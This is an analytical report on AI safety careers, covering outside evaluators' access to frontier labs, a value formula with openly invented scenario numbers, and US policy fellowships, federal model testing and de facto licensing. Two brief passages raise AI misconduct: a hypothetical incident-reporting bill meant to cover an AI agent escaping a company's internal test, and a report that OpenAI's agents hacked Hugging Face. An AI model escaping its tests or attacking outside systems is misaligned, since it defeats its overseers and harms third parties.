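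Anthropic's August account led to a narrower disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The evidence for whether a threshold like this has been crossed is ambiguous, and a company under commercial pressure has reason to interpret it in its own favour. That is harder to do unnoticed when an outsider reviews the company's judgement.

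These exchanges show that METR can criticise Anthropic and keep its access, and that Anthropic will answer criticism with more evidence. They don't show that Anthropic delayed a model or changed a training run because of METR. OpenAI, Google and Meta have a shorter public record of this kind of exchange, so it would be a mistake to assume they would respond the same way.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to let embedded evaluators see decisions as the company's staff make them. Anthropic expects the evaluators to follow how it trains and deploys models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it,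 and no settled way to pay for them.

Financial interests make independence harder to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI. That work may give its staff useful knowledge of how customers use the models, but it also gives them a commercial reason to avoid conclusions that would put customers off. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

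### Access required by law

Anthropic compares METR's team to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, though a bank can't tell its inspectors to leave. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but keeping that pledge depends on their continued goodwill.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would require AI companies to host government evaluators. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, which would give companies a financial reason to pay attention to what evaluators find. The draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in the middle of 2027,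 evaluators might not arrive until the end of 2028.

Such a law would open labs to the government but not necessarily to anyone else. University researchers would still depend on public models, and evaluators might have to keep most of what they learned confidential. But the law would create jobs that labs could not reserve for people they had trained themselves. As with the auditing proposal in Massachusetts, talent organisations would need to start training people before the law passes.

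### Three possible futures

The channels affect the value of training in different ways, and a rough formula helps to separate them:

V = q × L + (1 − q) × a

- V is the value of a year's work by someone who has trained in an independent programme.
- q is the chance that a frontier lab hires them onto a safety team.
- L is the value of a year's work on that team.
- a is the value of a year's safety work outside the labs, on a scale where 1 means outsiders have full access and labs act on their findings.

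All the inputs in the table below are invented. The L = 1.5 column assumes that a researcher inside a lab does 1.5 times as much good as an outside researcher with full access. The L = −0.5 column is for people who think that safety staff at labs do harm on balance.

| Scenario | q | a | V if L = 1.5 | V if L = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs stay open | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Labs admit only people they select | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
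| Labs close | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Labs stop hiring outsiders but still share access | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

**If labs stay open**, a trained researcher can still choose among employers and influence a lab from several of them. The rationale for MATS, Pivotal and SPAR still holds, although some will lose applicants to better-paid fellowships. Programmes' mentor lists would give an early sign of whether labs are staying open. MATS closed applications for its January 2027 round in early September, so mentors have to commit months before anyone knows where the fellows will end up. If lab staff keep signing up as mentors, at least some of them still want to train people outside their own company.

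Participation in METR's next assessment would be another sign of whether labs are staying open. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company pilot in late 2026. It named the companies that took part in the pilot, so readers would notice if one was missing from the next round, even if that company had used its right to withdraw quietly. Labs would also be becoming more open if they gave ordinary researchers some of the access that METR's team has, for instance by letting a university group run approved experiments on an internal model.

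**If labs admit only people they select**, a researcher's value depends heavily on passing the lab's test. A fellow accepted by Anthropic may be worth as much as before, but an equally skilled applicant it rejects can expect to achieve less, because they now miss out on access to models as well as a job. In the table, V falls from 1.08 to 0.60 for the average graduate of an independent programme, but this average doesn't show the widening gap between those who get in and those who don't.

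Fellowships that mainly prepare people for lab jobs would lose much of their purpose, or become preparatory courses for the labs' own programmes. Introductory courses would survive as a source of applicants. Programmes that train auditors would do well if labs let independent organisations choose their own staff, and badly if each lab had to approve every evaluator individually.

Some of this is already happening at Anthropic, where the company's own fellowships are an increasingly important route to a job. But METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval doesn't fit this scenario, since a company that wanted only friendly outsiders would have kept a veto. A clearer sign would be a rise in the share of new safety staff who came through the company's own fellowships, especially if lab employees also stopped mentoring for independent programmes. A lab might also start giving its own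 fellows access to internal models that it withholds from all other researchers.

**If labs close to outsiders**, they stop hiring newcomers, keep their best models and research to themselves, and end outside evaluations. They might do this to protect secrets from competitors and foreign governments, or because AI does the work that junior researchers used to do. In the table, the value of a year's technical work outside the labs falls to 0.20. Some value remains because outsiders can still study open models and sometimes discover methods that apply to secret ones.

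Technical fellowships aimed at labs would then be hard to justify. GovAI and Horizon would have a stronger case, since government might be the only institution able to make the labs open up again. Programmes that teach people to run evaluations would depend on a law like the SAFE AI Act to give their graduates access to the labs.

A company would probably cut off outsiders' access before it stopped hiring them, because it can end an evaluation in a day but would go on needing new staff for years. The first public signs might be longer gaps between finishing a model and releasing it, more redactions, and fewer papers about how the company trains its models. Later, the company might skip a fellowship cohort without announcing it. The debate that Mills describes would fit the start of this process, but it would also fit a company that delays a dangerous model's release until its researchers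 have made it safe.

### Fewer recruits as an improvement

Some people would welcome labs hiring fewer outsiders. The commenter under Asya Bergal's post who called fewer new lab employees "a plus not a minus" thought that explaining the risks did more good than research, and that one more technical alignment researcher was unlikely to make much difference. The commenter also saw promise in building tools that help governments and companies coordinate. On this view, if a lab stopped hiring MATS graduates, they would be free to do more useful work.

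The right-hand column of the table shows when this would be true. If L is −0.5, a trained researcher is worth 0.48 when labs stay open and 0.90 when labs stop hiring outsiders but still share access. Even if L is 1.5, losing the lab jobs reduces a researcher's value by only about a sixth, from 1.08 to 0.90. Funders who disagree about whether safety staff do good at labs can therefore agree on the value of protecting outside access.

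But if access closes as well, V falls to 0.20 on either view. The critic no longer has to worry that fellows will strengthen a lab, but they also can't find out what the lab has built or warn about it with much authority. Jacob Coxon's warning carried weight partly because he had worked at two frontier labs. Someone who has never seen an internal model would find it harder to persuade a minister that the danger is real.

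The commenter's argument also assumes that people who don't join labs will do the more useful work instead. A machine learning engineer who doesn't get a job at Anthropic may have no talent for explaining AI to the public, and may join another technology company. A talent organisation that shares the commenter's view would have to recruit different people and teach them to brief officials or write for newspapers rather than train models.

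## Placing people in government and policy roles

Horizon's fellows work in Congress, federal agencies and Washington think tanks, where they may help write rules that frontier labs must follow. The labs decide whom they hire and what outsiders may see, but they can't choose who drafts an AI bill for a senator. One risk of this route is that an election can replace everyone a fellow works for. Critics also object to private donors paying people who help make public policy.

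### From application to placement

Nadia couldn't become a Horizon fellow without the right to work in the United States. Suppose Maya, a 32-year-old American who tests medical software in Ohio, applies in August 2026 instead. She needs expertise in AI or another emerging technology, but she doesn't need policy experience. According to Binghamton University, applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

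From January to March, Maya keeps her job and trains part-time from home. She learns how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spends a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May, she looks for a host office, meaning the congressional office, agency or think tank where she will work. She decides where to apply, and Horizon makes introductions and prepares her for interviews. Most fellows receive more than one offer.

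Maya joins a senator's staff in the summer for a year, with a possible second year. Horizon pays her $130,000 plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits, but the senator's office directs all her work. Junior fellows, who are mostly recent graduates, earn $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. For 2027 Horizon has added a senior level for people with about 12 years' experience, who earn at least $190,000 and may advise senior decision-makers.

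The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies while continuing to pay them. Lazzaro (2023) writes in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill, although Congress has its own ethics rules for visiting fellows. The government sometimes reimburses the lender. It did so every month for the pay of Benjamin Buchanan, an AI specialist whom Georgetown University lent to the Biden White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

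Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it has to pay enough for engineers to consider government, but not so much that they leave when the fellowship ends. Most fellows then earned $105,000. Its newer AI Rapid Response Fellowship puts speed first. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries from $170,000 to more than $250,000 for experienced people who can start work on AI security in the executive branch immediately, preferably with a security clearance. Few federal jobs pay $250,000, so these fellows may be harder to keep.

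Horizon also supports people who aren't ready for a placement. Its Career Accelerator offers nine months of remote mentoring and up to $100,000 per participant, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*. Participants can use the money to live in Washington while working an unpaid policy job, which otherwise only people with savings could take.

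### Other routes into policy

GovAI trains people for policy work but leaves them to find jobs themselves. In Washington, it pays fellows $21,000 for three months of research on a question they choose, according to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. Fellows leave with a piece of research and new contacts. Someone who already works in a government office may be able to take part while keeping that job, so the fellowship could improve their work without changing their career. The programme is small. The *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) features 16 fellows, and the *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) features 36.

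The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group in Washington, helps people develop proposals that officials could adopt. It chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants. The fellows' subjects include how to evaluate frontier models for government use, strengthen protections against biological threats, and build a workforce that can keep AI systems safe, according to its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). Officials can use a proposal without hiring its author, but the author may then have no say in how others rewrite it.

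GovAI's applied track is the closest British equivalent to a Horizon placement. Some BlueDot and Pivotal alumni also go to UK AISI. GovAI has alumni, staff or affiliates with experience at the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. The programmes' lists of employers show that these routes exist, but not how many people have taken them or whether the employers would have found someone just as good without the programmes.

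There is some evidence of demand in Washington. Open Philanthropy, which designed the original version of the Horizon Fellowship in 2021, looked at two older schemes. In 2020 TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, received seven offers for each fellow it selected. In 2019, 100 offices were interested in 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). One more fellow would probably have gone to one of the 70 offices left without one, instead of displacing somebody. In the formula for added years, d would be close to 1 for the placement itself. But host offices don't pay fellows' salaries, and they may welcome free help that they would never pay for.

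### How many fellows stay in policy

Horizon's published success rates range from "over 90%" to 100%, partly because some give the share of fellows who found a host office and others give the share who stayed in policy afterwards. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment for donors, gives 100% for both. The 2025 advert for the fellowship, which the jobs site PCDN reposted, gives a lower figure for staying in policy.

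| Figure | What it measures | Group and date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Fellows who found a host office | More than 50 placed, undated | Founders Pledge |
| 100% | Fellows in policy or public service after finishing | Everyone who had finished by then | Founders Pledge |
| More than 90% | Alumni who moved into full-time policy or government jobs | "Dozens" of alumni, 2025 | PCDN |
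| Over 90% | The same | Alumni by July 2026 | Binghamton University |
| Nearly 100% | Fellows who found a host office | July 2026 | Binghamton University |

These figures are compatible. The 100% rate for staying in policy dates from when few fellows had finished, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. With 50 alumni, five departures would bring the rate down to 90%. The drop from 100% to "nearly 100%" in finding a host office suggests that at least one recent fellow didn't find one.

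"Policy and government" is a broad category that could include an official at the Commerce Department, a biotechnology analyst at a think tank and perhaps a lobbyist for an AI company. Horizon also doesn't say how long after the fellowship it checks where fellows work.

None of these figures shows what fellows would have done without Horizon. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, has studied that question for similar programmes. Its paper *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US fellowships and compares fellows with similarly motivated finalists. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. They remained significantly more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting.

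This is close to the comparison that no AI safety programme in the 17-programme audit had published. Finalists aren't a perfect control group, since selectors may have preferred the applicants most likely to stay. The eight-year result also can't come from Horizon, whose first fellows started in 2022. Still, the comparison is better evidence than a placement rate, and it supports the idea that getting in is the hard part for many people who want to work in government. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) found that similarly motivated people had different careers, which counts against the common description of the government's staff shortage as a crisis of motivation.

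Horizon Institute for Public Service planned to train and place 35 people in 2026, its largest cohort yet. If the same 30-percentage-point difference applied to Horizon, that cohort would add 10 or 11 people to government. At the 2027 rates for mid-level fellows, including stipends and relocation, 35 one-year placements would cost about $5.4 million, or roughly $500,000 for each person added. That is far more than AI Safety Camp's estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, but Horizon's money also pays for 35 years of full-time work in the host offices.

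### What a junior official can do

Most congressional offices have nobody who works only on AI. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone directly for that purpose. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first. In other offices, the person responsible for AI also covers other topics. Committee staff usually provide the technical knowledge in briefings, which members' own aides interpret and adjust to their member's priorities.

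After a few weeks, a fellow can therefore know more about AI than anyone else in the office. Suppose Maya's senator wants AI companies to report serious incidents, and the first draft of the bill covers only those that harm the public. Maya points out that this would miss an AI agent escaping from a company's internal test. She rewrites the definition, a lawyer checks the wording, and the senator introduces the bill.

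Maya's definition still has to become law. If the bill has a 5% chance of passing, her wording has a 60% chance of staying unchanged, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have spotted the gap, then she has a 1.5% chance of improving the law. That is low, but she may work on many bills, and each law would apply to every company it covers, while a MATS fellow's safeguard may reach only one lab.

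Fellows also brief the people who make decisions. Before a hearing, Maya might have ten minutes to explain to a senator why a company's safety test doesn't support its conclusion, and the senator might then ask the company's chief executive about it. The answer can go on the public record even if no bill passes. Letters can have a similar effect, because a member can send one without winning a vote. An AI policy fellow who was about to start in Congress told Washington and Lee University that the job would include pitching members ideas for legislation, letters and hearings.

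Choosing whom to consult is a less visible power. A company's lobbyist will call the senator's office without an invitation, but an academic who studies AI incidents may not. If Maya knows three such academics, she can arrange for the senator to hear from them. But she may call people she met through Horizon and overlook a trade union or a civil rights group that has different concerns.

A fellow who stays may eventually get a job with more authority, which can include the power to hire. Jason Matheny, who ran the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown before joining the Biden White House, could hire people there as well as advise, and he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan from CSET. It may take a fellow ten years or more to reach that level. If powerful AI arrives sooner, most of the fellowship's value will come from its first year or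 two.

### Cases on record

Zwetsloot's clearest example of a fellow making a difference is unrelated to AI. A member of the first cohort helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. The fellow worked in a new office that Zwetsloot said might otherwise have struggled to find staff. This claim directly addresses whether someone else would have filled the role, but it comes from the organisation that placed the fellow.

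For AI, the documented cases mostly concern export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites Horizon's own profiles of two fellows who worked on these controls. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers the controls, and researched whether they could reduce risks from combining AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles describe the fellows' work but not whether it changed any rules.

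The Examiner also mentions Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, whose office hosted a Horizon fellow. Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which aims to give American customers priority in buying the best chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it, so it's unclear whether the fellow worked on it at all.

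Buchanan's influence is better documented, but he was a specialist, not a junior fellow, and he was recruited by a senior official, not placed by Horizon. The news outlet Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's chip restrictions. According to the Examiner, the Trump administration later rescinded the rule. One expert in the executive branch can evidently help produce a major policy, but the next president can undo it without Congress's approval.

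Think tanks can also affect decisions from outside government. Matheny, who now runs the RAND Corporation, told staff in October 2023 that its analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. He was praising his own organisation's work at an internal meeting, so his account needs support from the officials who received the analyses.

An evaluator could look for that support by comparing drafts. If Maya's definition first appears in a version she edited and remains in the final law, her contribution is visible. A member of Congress could also name staff who persuaded them to change their mind. Neither check would capture every contribution, because a good adviser sometimes stops a bad clause before anyone writes it down.

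### The objection to private funding

An October 2023 Politico investigation found that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro's summary for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a member of the Judiciary Committee, which had recently announced plans for AI licensing, also had a fellow working on these issues. That fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

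Open Philanthropy had financial ties to AI companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. Critics feared that fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would restrain technology companies. Lazzaro saw the operation as an attempt to influence officials "quietly from the inside".

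If a donor wants rules that make his shares more valuable, selling them would help, but it wouldn't address the influence of his priorities. If he sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone and pays for staff who agree, people who care more about discrimination or jobs would still have fewer aides.

Zwetsloot answered both concerns a month later in his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He said he had run the fellowship independently even while Open Philanthropy was incubating it, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts set the agenda. Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. He added that some fellows from AI companies are quite critical of their former employers because of what they saw there.

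Open Philanthropy, the funder, explained its aims before the investigation. In its 2021 call for applicants, it said it considered AI and biotechnology top priorities and wanted to help people interested in those areas gain experience of US policy. It sought applicants with an interest or expertise in the technologies' "long-term societal impacts". In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer gains personally from those shares, but as long as the charity holds them, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

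Horizon's reply deals well with the fear that a donor tells Maya what to write, but it is less convincing about selection. A funder doesn't need to give instructions if applicants already share its priorities, and the 2021 call asked for such people. Horizon now says it does not screen for ideology. A source close to the organisation told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. An anonymous survey of fellows' views before and after placement would be stronger evidence than either side's examples.

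Private support for congressional staff is common. The House Democratic Caucus publishes a list of outside programmes that place interns and fellows in members' offices, including one that supplies 20 disabled interns each summer. AAAS and TechCongress were placing scientists and technologists before Horizon existed. Horizon has since funded both, along with the Federation of American Scientists, according to tax data in Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*. The 2023 placements drew more criticism because one funder with links to AI companies had fellows in so many of the offices writing AI policy.

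Horizon's funding has grown and in some ways become harder to trace. The Examiner reports that Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 2024 gifts of $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, which let people give to charity without being publicly named. Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum, but outsiders can't check this unless it names them.

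### Later attacks

Republicans took up the objection in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz opened an investigation into outside funding of Biden administration staff and wrote to four agencies. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, the agencies had completed more than 100 actions required by an executive order on AI but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, so he suspected that privately paid fellows had done some of the work. He gave no count of such fellows. His most useful point was that agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office.

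The critics in Politico's reporting feared that the fellows would weaken rules on technology companies, whereas Cruz feared too much regulation. He accused large AI companies of using the Biden administration to pursue an "anti-competitive agenda". Yet he has also complained that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Founders Pledge quotes that remark in its case for funding Horizon.

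In a November 2024 letter, reproduced in part in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. He argued that GovAI was based in Britain, lobbied American officials and had an American branch that was merely a shell. He also thought it had helped shape a federal guidance document on the misuse of powerful models. The document cites GovAI several times, which is better evidence of influence than most placement schemes can offer.

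GovAI now describes itself as an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary, and it has an office in Washington. That would answer part of Cruz's complaint, though GovAI may have reorganised for other reasons.

In an article about Horizon, apparently from autumn 2025, the Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the paper that it was a conflict of interest for the AI industry to insert staff who might write laws about AI. Horizon repeated that host organisations direct the fellows' work. In April 2026 the Examiner used government documents to examine Buchanan's appointment. It acknowledged that his ties to a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy didn't mean donors had dictated his views. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President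 Biden and the senior White House staff".

The Examiner reported no change to the 1970 act, and Buchanan pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. Congress could address much of the objection without ending the fellowships by requiring each office to publish a fellow's name, previous employer and source of pay, and to keep fellows away from decisions that directly affect a company in which they or their funder hold shares. Horizon would find the second rule difficult to follow if it doesn't know whose money comes through a donor-advised fund.

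### After the 2025 change of administration

Horizon's programme continued after the change from Biden to Trump. Its alumni now work in the State Department and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department), and in early 2026 Horizon was preparing its largest cohort. Founders Pledge quoted Biden's secretary of state on the government's need for expertise, and the Rapid Response Fellowship now recruits for Trump's executive branch. Horizon hasn't published how many executive branch placements fell through in 2025, so it's unclear how much the transition disrupted the programme.

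Working with both parties has helped these programmes. A programme whose alumni all worked for one party would lose most of its access whenever that party lost an election. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has recruited Horizon fellows. Horizon also runs a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, which has its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Horizon Institute for Public Service (2026) says that many people who attended earlier workshops went on to that fellowship or to one of Horizon's programmes. GovAI calls its Washington fellowship bipartisan.

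Democrats will also take over the majority in Congress in January 2027, according to Dille (2026), *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Irwin explains that this matters for staff because the majority party hires most of the committee experts other offices rely on. An AI specialist on a Republican committee staff may have to look for another job. One in a Republican member's own office may be able to stay, but will have less influence over which bills advance. A Democratic committee might hire several former fellows in the same month.

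The federal centre for testing AI has had a harder time. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, and the request has raised concerns about its independence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the "tiny" division has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

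CAISSI is still active. In October, through a partnership with the centre, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it the first benchmark from the partnership. Technical staff can therefore still contribute to public work, though in this case a company published the result.

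A fellow who is a good evaluator would make a bigger difference at CAISI than in a larger organisation, because its team is tiny. But the centre has no permanent leader, so if the White House objected to a finding, the fellow would have nobody to defend it.

### Federal testing and de facto licensing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models before release. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how the testing is supposed to work. National security agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. A developer may then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify for the framework. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

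The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut off its Fable 5 model, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the United States has no clear public process for such restrictions. By 26 June, OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, concludes that the order has created an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Lawfare's analysis of October 2026 and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reach much the same view from other parts of the political spectrum.

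If the government can delay a release, technical staff have more to contribute. Someone has to design the benchmark, run it and decide whether a model's score reflects its real ability. Thirty days include about 21 working days, so if a thorough test of one dangerous ability takes an evaluator ten working days, one person can run two tests before the deadline and five people can run ten. The Rapid Response Fellowship directly addresses this need, and its preference for people with security clearances makes sense when the benchmark is classified.

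The testing could also outlast the current policy. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rejects mandatory licensing but builds the measuring tools such a system would need. A future Congress could give those tools a basis in law, and the people who built them would be the obvious candidates to run them. The draft bill to place government evaluators inside labs would create more jobs of this kind.

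Secrecy limits what those people can achieve. The White House finalised the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still not public. If nobody outside government has seen a benchmark, only insiders can point out its flaws. A fellow at an agency could do so, but if a superior ignores the warning, the fellow may have no lawful way to tell anyone else.

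Political control may matter more than secrecy. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order continues the administration's habit of using broad executive discretion to bypass ordinary rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules. In such a system, the president's advisers can restrict a model that passed every test or approve one that failed. If they treat a test result as one consideration among many, a better test improves their decisions only a little.

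If White House officials act on 80% of an evaluator's warnings about dangerous models, each additional serious problem the evaluator finds in a model they would otherwise have approved has an 80% chance of affecting its release. If they act on only 10%, the evaluator's agency would need eight times as many findings to have the same effect. More fellows could help the agency produce those findings, but they couldn't make officials act on them. It isn't public whether technical staff recommended shutting off Fable 5, opposed it or learned of it afterwards.

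Fellows outside the executive branch have more freedom to challenge its policies. The FAI writer could criticise the licensing regime under the think tank's name within weeks, although FAI works with Horizon and hosts some of its fellows. A congressional fellow can help a member demand that the White House publish the framework, or draft a bill that replaces discretion with published rules. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require frontier companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He introduced it about a month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Irwin describes it as the only bill so far that would have forced OpenAI to be transparent about the attack.

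In 2023, critics worried about the Horizon fellow in Blumenthal's office while his committee was planning to license AI. In 2026, an administration that had promised to get government out of the industry's way imposed something close to licensing by executive order. No public evidence shows that a Horizon fellow helped bring this about. If one did, the work was probably classified, so Horizon couldn't list it among its fellows' accomplishments.
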